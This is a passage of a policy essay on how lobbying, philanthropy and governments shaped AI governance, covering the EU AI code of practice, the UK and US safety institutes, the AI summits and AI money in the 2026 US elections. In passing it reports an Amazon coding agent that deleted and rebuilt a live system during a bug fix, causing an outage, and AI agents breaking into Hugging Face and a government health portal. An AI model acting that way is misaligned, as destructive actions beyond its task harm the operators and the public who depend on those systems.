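According to lobbying papers, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask governments to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk. The next draft, the third, made that change. This is fairly strong evidence of influence because the request was specific and the change followed it.

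There was also a legal argument for the change, because the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. The risk of a model helping someone build a bomb grows as models improve, but even a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants. Under the third draft, which applied this test, developers were to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to such abilities. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could have kept discrimination on the list without contradicting the Act.

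Meyer (2025) reports that by March 2025, lawmakers who had helped write the Act were worried and blamed lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration. The US mission to the EU later sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, according to Euronews (2025). In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few American companies privileged access in the last stage of drafting. EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the text, Dawn reported in July. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission stresses that independent experts wrote the code. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate.

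Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts diluted the code until protections for human rights were optional. This describes the third draft better than the final text, which restored a duty to consider those rights. The final text also generally expects outside evaluators to test the most capable models, a requirement that Microsoft had helped keep out of the Act.

Discrimination, a rights risk, was demoted from the mandatory list while catastrophic risks stayed on it. This comes closer to crowding out than anything in the American cases. But Google and Microsoft asked for the change, and there is no sign that safety groups did. Uuk, who had campaigned with rights groups in 2022, complained in 2025 that the Commission's friendliness to business was mainly helping large technology companies. The safety field contributed indirectly by promoting the idea of regulating models according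 to how capable they are, which gave the companies a respectable reason to leave out harms that any model can cause.

### Who signed

Meta, Google and OpenAI hesitated when the code came out, as Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* reports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft then signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, and so did OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

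xAI's choice suggests that promises about catastrophic risk cost a developer less than promises about copyright. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Publishers and authors can sue for money, whereas a developer that expects no catastrophe may see little cost in preparing for one.

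The companies could also threaten not to sign. A voluntary code that the main developers had not signed would have embarrassed the Commission, so the drafters had a reason to offer concessions even if no lobbyist had persuaded them.

### The Digital Omnibus

European companies then focused on the high-risk rules. In July 2025, a coalition that included Mistral, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy asked for a pause in the Act, according to BeBeez. IAPP reported that the Commission said at the time it would not delay enforcement. That November, the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

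The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* describes a negotiating meeting in 2026 that ended without a deal, mainly because of a dispute over machinery and medical devices. The amendment eventually took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

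The delay had a practical justification, since companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply. But the same companies had lobbied for the delay, and the Commission had rejected a pause a year earlier, when the standards were already late. The missing standards and the lobbying probably both mattered. Safety donors are a poor explanation, because the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses that have no connection to those donors. The strictest duties for general-purpose models affect only a few developers, most of them American, and OpenAI has less political weight in Berlin than factory owners and carmakers do.

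The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban followed a scandal at the start of the year over sexualised images of women and children made by xAI's chatbot Grok. That scandal and voters' anger explain the ban better than research funding does. The ban also shows that a rights-based rule could still advance quickly while companies were winning delays elsewhere.

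The Commission's first draft included the rules for high-risk uses, but they will be among the last to apply. The developer of a new frontier model must already assess whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, while a company that sells software for screening job applicants has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules.

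## Government money, AI safety institutes and the summits

American legislators and European officials relied mostly on safety research funded by companies and philanthropies. In 2023 Britain decided to fund its own research. Ministers can tell government researchers what to study, which a donor to a university is not supposed to do.

### How Britain's taskforce became an institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised to maintain its annual funding for the rest of the decade if the need continued, and claimed that no other country was spending as much on AI safety. The £100 million was worth about $125 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy was spending on AI safety in a year. But the taskforce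 also had to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reports that the science ministry kept those jobs. The £100 million therefore probably overstates the safety budget.

The taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute, and many came from organisations that companies and philanthropists had built up. Jade Leung came from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, and the government said he would sell his personal holdings in companies building frontier models. The taskforce's first outside partners included ARC Evals (later METR) and the Center for AI Safety, both of which had received money from Open Philanthropy. Donors had therefore helped to train the people the British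 state hired, without giving the state any money. Officials had few alternatives in 2023, because hardly anyone else had tested frontier models for dangerous abilities.

The UK government gave the institute priority access to a £300 million network of public supercomputers (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*), so it does not have to rent computers from the companies it tests. But it needs those companies' models and has no legal power to demand them. The leading developers had pledged to give the taskforce "priority access" to their models, and ministers hoped the pledge would also apply to the institute. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of those developers had still not let the institute test a model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic did so later that year. Because the institute depends on developers' goodwill, it has a reason not to embarrass them, regardless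 of who pays its staff.

### The Bletchley guest list

Sunak opened the institute at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, attended, along with the largest AI developers. The government's list of academic and civil society guests included Open Philanthropy and several of its grantees, such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Critics of the safety field also attended, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

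Trade unions and community groups were largely absent from the summit. In an open letter to Sunak that the Trades Union Congress helped to organise, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and concentrated on speculative dangers. The government's definition of AI safety covered social and economic harm, so by that definition the unions had as much claim to expertise as anyone. But the summit was about frontier models, and officials invited people who knew about them. This fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point about who counts as an expert.

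### What an institute that tests models can see

A tester can ask a model to plan a cyberattack, compare its answer with an expert's, and repeat the test with the safeguards switched off. For some weapons, only a government can run the test properly, because marking the answers requires secret knowledge. The 2023 plan also included tests for biased answers and for signs that a model could deceive its operators or copy itself. The government said the institute would not declare any system "safe", would take no responsibility for release decisions, and might fail to find the full extent of a model's abilities.

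A test of the model also misses much of what happens after release. If a recruiter uses a chatbot to rank applicants, the institute can send the chatbot identical CVs under different names and compare the scores. But this doesn't show whether the recruiter overrules bad rankings or whether a rejected applicant can appeal. *Signals in the Noise* describes this as a gap between evaluating models and monitoring them in use, and cites an Amazon coding agent that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues similarly that many harms in Africa come from how institutions use AI, not from how capable the model is.

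The British plan anticipated this problem. It proposed to study social effects partly after release, using incident reports and data on how people use AI, though companies hold most of that data.

Testing also helps some governance frameworks more than others. The institute's results are directly useful to a legislator setting the level of dangerous ability that triggers a rule, but they offer little to someone drafting a competition law or a right of appeal for job applicants. By paying for one kind of evidence, the government made laws based on testing easier to write. The institute, which isn't a regulator, didn't have to recommend any framework for this to happen.

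### Two changes of government

Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and renamed the body the AI Security Institute the following February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and a separate agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. It also said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech or bias, although bias had been one of the original testing topics. The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*.

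He was right about most of it. The institute's research agenda of May 2025 still covered loss of control, biological and chemical misuse, and AI's influence on people's beliefs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the institute also gave grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for research on protecting wider society.

At Bletchley, the United States had announced its own institute within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was much smaller than the British one, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. In March 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to partner researchers and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

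| Topic | Britain after February 2025 | United States after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept | Not among the risks named in the new mission |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped as a focus | Fairness dropped; "ideological bias" added |
| Crime, such as fraud and child abuse | Added | Not named in the new mission |
| Foreign AI systems | No new programme announced | Added, including searches for hidden backdoors |
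| Foreign regulation | No new programme announced | Added: the centre is to resist "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology |

The American centre soon acted on its new instructions. In September 2025 it published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that measured, among other things, how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Within the US government, it had become less acceptable to ask whether a model treats people unequally and more acceptable to ask whether it repeats a rival's propaganda.

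This is clearer evidence of funder influence than anything in the philanthropies' record. The state openly gave an existing body new instructions, and the body's published work changed within months. Elected ministers are entitled to direct their own agencies, but a researcher who relies on government money because it seems more neutral than Google's or Coefficient's can expect the funded topics to change after an election.

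Both countries kept national security topics. Safety donors wanted this, but almost any defence ministry would have wanted it too. Bias was the topic most at risk of being dropped, because its main supporters were civil rights groups and foundations that neither new government was trying to please.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name, the British institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, a traditional safety subject. The fund, called the Alignment Project, pools money and computing from its backers, which at first included public bodies in Britain and Canada, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million and the fund announced its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

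A pooled fund makes it hard to tell whose money paid for which result. This protects researchers because no single backer can easily punish one of them, but it also hides how much they depend on their backers. METR refuses money from the companies whose models it tests, whereas the British institute runs a fund that some of those companies contribute to.

The effect of OpenAI's gift of about £5.6 million can be at least partly traced. Researchers had applied months before OpenAI joined, so the gift couldn't have changed what they proposed. The company said its money would support more of the projects that the fund had already vetted, and the gift increased the number of alignment projects that went ahead. Its effect on law is probably small, as with interpretability research.

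### Four summits, four hosts

The Bletchley summit was the first in a series. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes a shift from a narrow concern with safety towards inclusion and development.

| Summit | Host's emphasis | Frameworks and proposals that entered | Governments that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier AI | Government testing of models, and a shared scientific report | 28 countries and the EU |
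| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Company safety policies, and cooperation between institutes | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) |
| Paris, February 2025 | Jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest | Avoiding concentrated market power | About 60, without the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | People, Planet and Progress | Wider access to computing and other AI resources | 88 |

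The differences between the summits are matters of degree. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned bias and privacy as well as catastrophe, and the New Delhi declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI. But the Paris declaration, 15 months after Bletchley, barely mentioned catastrophic risk, which had been the main subject at Bletchley.

Safety philanthropy can't explain that change, because its giving rose throughout. The hosts' interests explain it better. France wanted investment and had Mistral to promote, and it helped pay for Current AI, the public-interest fund that opened at the summit. India wanted access to technology that a few foreign companies control. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain said the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national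 security. It renamed its institute three days later. The timing raised suspicion that Britain was following the United States, but the two decisions also fit a government that had come to care more about security than about social harm.

A new summit host doesn't necessarily reduce the companies' influence either. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), published for the New Delhi summit, the researcher Chinasa Okolo warns that large companies use talk of "AI for development" to reach poorer countries' consumers and data. She recommends that those countries learn from one another instead.

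None of the four declarations is binding, but they brought governance frameworks into official discussion. Of those frameworks, only company safety policies have clearly become law since.

### Does American and British money set the world's agenda?

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that Britain and the United States dominate the debate. They use "Global Majority" to mean marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. They say these countries too often sign agreements after others have drafted them. They also argue that investment in AI reinforces the imbalance, because the countries that build the technology gain more say over its rules. *Signals in the Noise* cites them for the narrower claim that research priorities follow funding and that American and British funding reproduces the global divide.

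The evidence for the broad claim is stronger. Okolo and Raji show that talent, patents and data centres are concentrated in a few countries. But a country could dominate investment in AI without its safety funders influencing which governance frameworks are taken seriously.

Their survey of national laws even suggests the opposite. Bills in Brazil, Chile and Mexico sort AI systems by risk, much as the EU does, so the EU seems to have influenced them more than the safety institutes did. Mexico's 2024 bill would require official approval before an AI system goes into use, and a 2023 Kenyan bill includes licences. Licensing was therefore drafted into bills in countries where the safety donors have spent little, though it never became federal law in the US. The African Union's strategy covers damage to the environment and to African values, neither of which came from the Bletchley summit.

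The criticism applies better to the institutions around the summits. Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it and put its secretariat in the British institute. The report avoids policy recommendations, but a government that pays for a summary of the science has some say over which science other governments read. The testing model also spreads through rankings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries partly on whether they have a national safety research body and a dedicated funding programme. A government that spent the same money studying errors in its welfare system might score lower.

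Leaving countries out has practical costs as well. Encode (2025) warned that companies could exploit the gaps by moving to places with weaker rules.

### What China and the UN have proposed

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the alternatives China has published: a Global AI Governance Initiative, two versions of a safety framework and a global action plan. They call for a balance between development and safety. The initiative also objects to countries obstructing one another's progress in AI, which suits China because it faces American controls on chips. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. Like Britain in 2023, China wants to host other governments' discussions of AI.

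The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue open to every member state. These address part of Okolo and Raji's complaint, since poorer countries no longer need an invitation from a rich host. But they don't give those countries the staff or computers to check what a developer tells them.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text differed greatly from the one his summit had produced 21 months earlier. Developers promised to disclose known risks, to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". California had dropped a mandatory shutdown power along with SB 1047. Governments also revived liability, though only as a principle, by recognising the need for clear responsibility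 after large-scale damage.

The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Neither list included the US, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration also omits discrimination, workers and market power, although the 2025 declaration had included market power.

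The four civil society signatories on the Canadian list were three AI safety organisations and a French foreign policy institute. One of them, Bengio's LawZero, has received money from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. Safety donors' grantees were therefore well placed to support the change of subject. But AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal since the 2025 summit, and those break-ins explain the change better than the funding does.

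Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He spoke at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, where participants wanted frontier models to stay under human control and computing chips to be shared in regional pools, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Evidently a summit can address both safety and development. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines, and repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Guterres can't impose any of this, and governments would still have to settle who would inspect the developers and who would pay.

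On 30 November, Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a third plan, a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Its four parts are human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for public benefit. The compact doesn't yet include penalties or a limit on what companies may build, and military AI, which worries Guterres most, is not one of the four parts. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to call Sam Altman.

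The AI Security Institute will publish details of the standards for discussion. It also supplied the warning behind the plan, in a letter to Burnham dated the day before his announcement. This is the most direct route from state-funded research to a policy proposal in the history of the institutes. The suspicion that METR creates demand for its own services could also be raised about a government body that warns of a danger and then drafts the standards for it. But the letter is an odd way to promote testing, because in it the institute wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Independent experts could therefore check whether a company had followed the new standards, but not certify that its model was safe.

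## AI money in the 2026 US elections

Lobbyists and researchers try to persuade officials already in office, but before the November 2026 midterm elections, people with AI fortunes also tried to influence who was elected. Most of their money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president was a leading donor to one network of super PACs, and Anthropic gave $40 million to the group behind that network's main rival.

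### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single federal rule that overrides state AI laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the network's backers believe regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. The claim about incumbents is Stigler's argument, although Brockman, one of the network's funders, runs an incumbent.

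The network copied a method the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want regulation, and rewarding friends in both parties. Such a fund can influence legislators even if it isn't spent, because a legislator who fears an expensive attack may stay quiet about AI.

In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *The Influence Machine* points out that this total included commitments as well as contributions, and some of the commitments fell through. Some of the network's money went to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, says that the network routed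 more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Public First, Guardrails Alliance and individual donors

Two former members of Congress launched Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. It is a non-profit tied to three political committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The company said the July gift "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*). The gift can still free up other donors' money for candidates, because it can pay for salaries and for advertisements about AI policy. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic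 CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

Anthropic was not Public First Action's only large donor. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group said in June it had raised that amount, and that Anthropic had given only the first $20 million by then. Non-profits of this kind generally don't have to name their donors, so the public can't check who gave the rest.

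Guardrails Alliance has less money and different concerns. It had raised $11.7 million by October, from donors including AI company employees and teachers' unions. Gage classes it as "AI populist", meaning it worries more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. It wants AI industry money to embarrass any candidate who accepts it.

Researchers and investors also gave as individuals. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) puts spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million. The donors included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, said he started giving because of what Leading the Future was doing. Donors told Curi that they cared less about particular policies than about industry money scaring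 candidates into silence. If so, they weren't trying to promote any one governance framework, although the candidates they chose mostly favoured regulation.

The most reliable figures come from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, because the filings record money that a committee has received or spent. Several of the totals in circulation measure something else. For example, the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts gifts from AI companies and their leaders to groups on either side.

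| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $27.9 million | Pro-industry super PACs' spending on federal races, to 6 November | FEC filings, in Gage |
| $44.4 million | Safety and populist super PACs' spending on federal races, to 6 November | FEC filings, in Gage |
| $48 million | Spending by safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October | An analysis given to Curi |
| $80 million | Public First Action's fundraising, to June | The group's own figure, in Axios |
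| Over $140 million | Leading the Future's contributions and pledges, to April | The network's own figure, in Axios |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies and their leaders, to September | Campaign Legal Center |

These amounts can't be added together, because several of them count the same dollars at different stages. But the filings show that advocates of regulation outspent the industry's super PACs in federal races, the reverse of the pattern in lobbying. In state races, Meta was funding super PACs in Texas and California, and Meta and Google were both backing another focused on California's legislature, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

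### OpenAI's staff against its president

Yildirim (2026) writes in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the Brockmans originally promised Leading the Future $50 million. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman then told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction". Curi attributes the decision partly to a revolt inside the company. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used internal messages to trace the dispute back to at least 1 June.

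By then some OpenAI employees were already giving to the other side. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's largest employee donors had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. Anthropic's employees gave in line with their chief executive.

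OpenAI's staff did not side with Brockman, as they should have if employers determined their workers' politics. Many of them also own shares in the company, so the rules they supported could cost them money. Anthropic's staff are harder to interpret. They may have adopted their employer's views, but people who already feared AI would also have been more likely to apply there.

The employees' gifts were tiny compared with $25 million, though they may have been more useful per dollar. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* explains that a super PAC can't coordinate its advertisements with the campaign it supports, while a candidate can spend direct gifts on whatever the campaign needs most. Federal law limits the size of direct gifts, so a campaign needs many donors to raise much from them, and AI companies employ thousands of well-paid potential donors.

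### What the money bought

The June primary in New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, drew the most AI money. Sledge calculates that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, 42 percent of what they spent on all the primaries. The table shows some other races with AI money, using results from Gage and Stan.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
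| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $3.2 million in filings, $4.8 million in press reports, for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican). Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
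| California's 11th District | Public First for Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Wiener won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First, which backed Bores, spent nearly twice as much on the race as Leading the Future did. Lasher might have won even if neither network had spent anything, because he had other advantages, including having worked for the district's retiring congressman.

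Party explains the November results better than AI money does. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Public First supported candidates of both parties with much the same message, and the Democrats it backed won while most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, and the Democrat won.

The same problem affects the most impressive record of the year. Gage counts 11 candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, tried to beat, and all 11 lost. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so there were only ten candidates, and nine of them were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, is better evidence that the attacks worked, but it is only one race.

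A fair test would compare similar candidates in similar districts who differed only in how much AI money they attracted. The networks' choice of races makes that difficult. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge, and Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Wins there don't show whether its money can change votes, though backing a winner may earn it the gratitude of someone who will serve in Congress for decades.

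Election results also can't show how many legislators kept quiet about AI for fear of being targeted as Bores was. Some candidates clearly weren't intimidated. After the June primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the industry's spending had made AI more visible to voters. Bores said much the same about the campaign against him. Leading the Future's spending against regulation may therefore have helped put it on the agenda.

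Events probably did more, though. Polling cited by Johnston suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic than in the previous year. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That question combined two subjects, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on testing frontier models.

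### The federal override

Leading the Future's main aim had already suffered a setback in Congress when the network launched. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Republican leaders considered adding an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill that autumn, but again failed to get one through.

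President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with laws identified as burdensome could lose some federal broadband money. But a president can't repeal a state law by order. A general override needs an act of Congress, which Leading the Future was still asking for in November 2026. The frontier AI laws in California and New York remained law.

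Public First supports some federal AI legislation. Anthropic said of its first gift that the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (KERA News, 2026). Public First Action's first advertisement praised Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had proposed the amendment that removed the ten-year freeze. It supported her bill to write Trump's call for a national framework into law, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The disagreement is over how strict federal rules must be before states give up their own.

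Carpenter and Moss associate overriding state law with corrosive capture. Supporters reasonably answer that a start-up can't easily follow 50 different laws. That justifies having a single national law, but not one that imposes no duties. A ten-year freeze on state laws with no federal duties in their place looks much more like corrosive capture than a national law with duties like California's would.

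Leading the Future told Curi that AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about it should build a broad coalition. An override would normally need 60 votes as well. After the elections, it would also have to pass a House with many more Democrats, including Wiener, who wrote California's law.

### What each side says about the other's money

Critics of Anthropic say it is paying for rules that would favour it. Bass called the company's network a "regulatory capture machine". The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) similarly argues that compulsory outside evaluation would give power to METR, and compares safety researchers to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation.

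A Trump political adviser made such charges in a memo that circulated in the White House in September. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the adviser accused effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built its network. Both have denied belonging to the movement. The Amodeis do have family ties to Open Philanthropy, but the memo's complaints about veganism and shrimp are irrelevant to who gains from AI rules.

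The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claims that Anthropic-backed effective altruist organisations have spent $6 billion supporting Democrats and left-wing causes, which is hard to believe. Recorded spending by the safety and populist super PACs on federal races is less than 1 percent of that, and some of that spending supported Republicans. The claim might be defensible if it counts a decade of charitable grants as support for left-wing causes, but then most of the money has nothing to do with elections.

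The accusation is easier to judge against what Public First asked for. Its questionnaire for candidates covered transparency, children's safety, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between state and federal power. A federal transparency law like California's SB 53, which applies mainly to large developers, would do little to keep newcomers out. Mandatory outside evaluation would fit the critics' theory better, because it would create work for organisations close to Anthropic's donors, but it would also expose Anthropic to more reviews like METR's in October.

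In a September analysis of the campaign against safety groups, Johnston directed the same accusation at their opponents. He sorted the posts he collected into nine lines of attack, including ridicule of effective altruism, criticism of METR and the claim that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Each became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz were among the accounts that promoted them. Johnston suspects coordination, but a sudden rise would also be expected if many people with the same interests reacted separately to the same news.

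His publication later found stronger signs of paid promotion. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share mostly pro-industry articles. Most didn't disclose any payment, but one who did named Build American AI, Leading the Future's affiliate. Safety groups have recruited content creators too, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

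The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political spending, rejects both sides' claims to speak for the public. It treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders as one small group of donors who drown out everyone else, and argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The 2026 results don't support that last claim very well, at least for Leading the Future.

### The frameworks without a super PAC

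Gage finds that the AI ethics camp had influence but no political spending. No AI super PAC made discriminatory hiring software or police surveillance its main issue. This is partly because charitable foundations such as Ford and MacArthur can't legally pay to elect candidates. The same rule applies to the foundations that fund AI safety, but the safety side also had a company and hundreds of well-paid employees who could give in other ways, while rights advocates have few such donors.

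Competition law had no major sponsor either, and here the donors' interests are a good explanation. Breaking up the partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies would hurt Anthropic, which relies on Amazon and Google, and OpenAI, which relies on Microsoft. Public ownership would be worse for all of them. Guardrails Alliance came closest to these frameworks by asking who controls AI, but it campaigned mainly against particular candidates.

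The policy that won most clearly in November, local limits on data centres, was one that the largest AI donors had either opposed or ignored. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Leading the Future had campaigned against candidates who wanted to halt construction. FEC filings don't cover local measures, so they wouldn't show whether other donors helped. Neither network prioritised the bill in Congress to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

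## Proposals to pause or ban superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would hurt AI companies more than any other framework except perhaps public ownership, because they couldn't comply by hiring more lawyers and testers. If funders can keep ideas from reaching lawmakers, they had strong reason to block this one, yet it became a Senate bill in September 2026.

### From six months to a prohibition

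On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If developers refused, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. No leading developer agreed to pause. Musk announced a new AI company that July.

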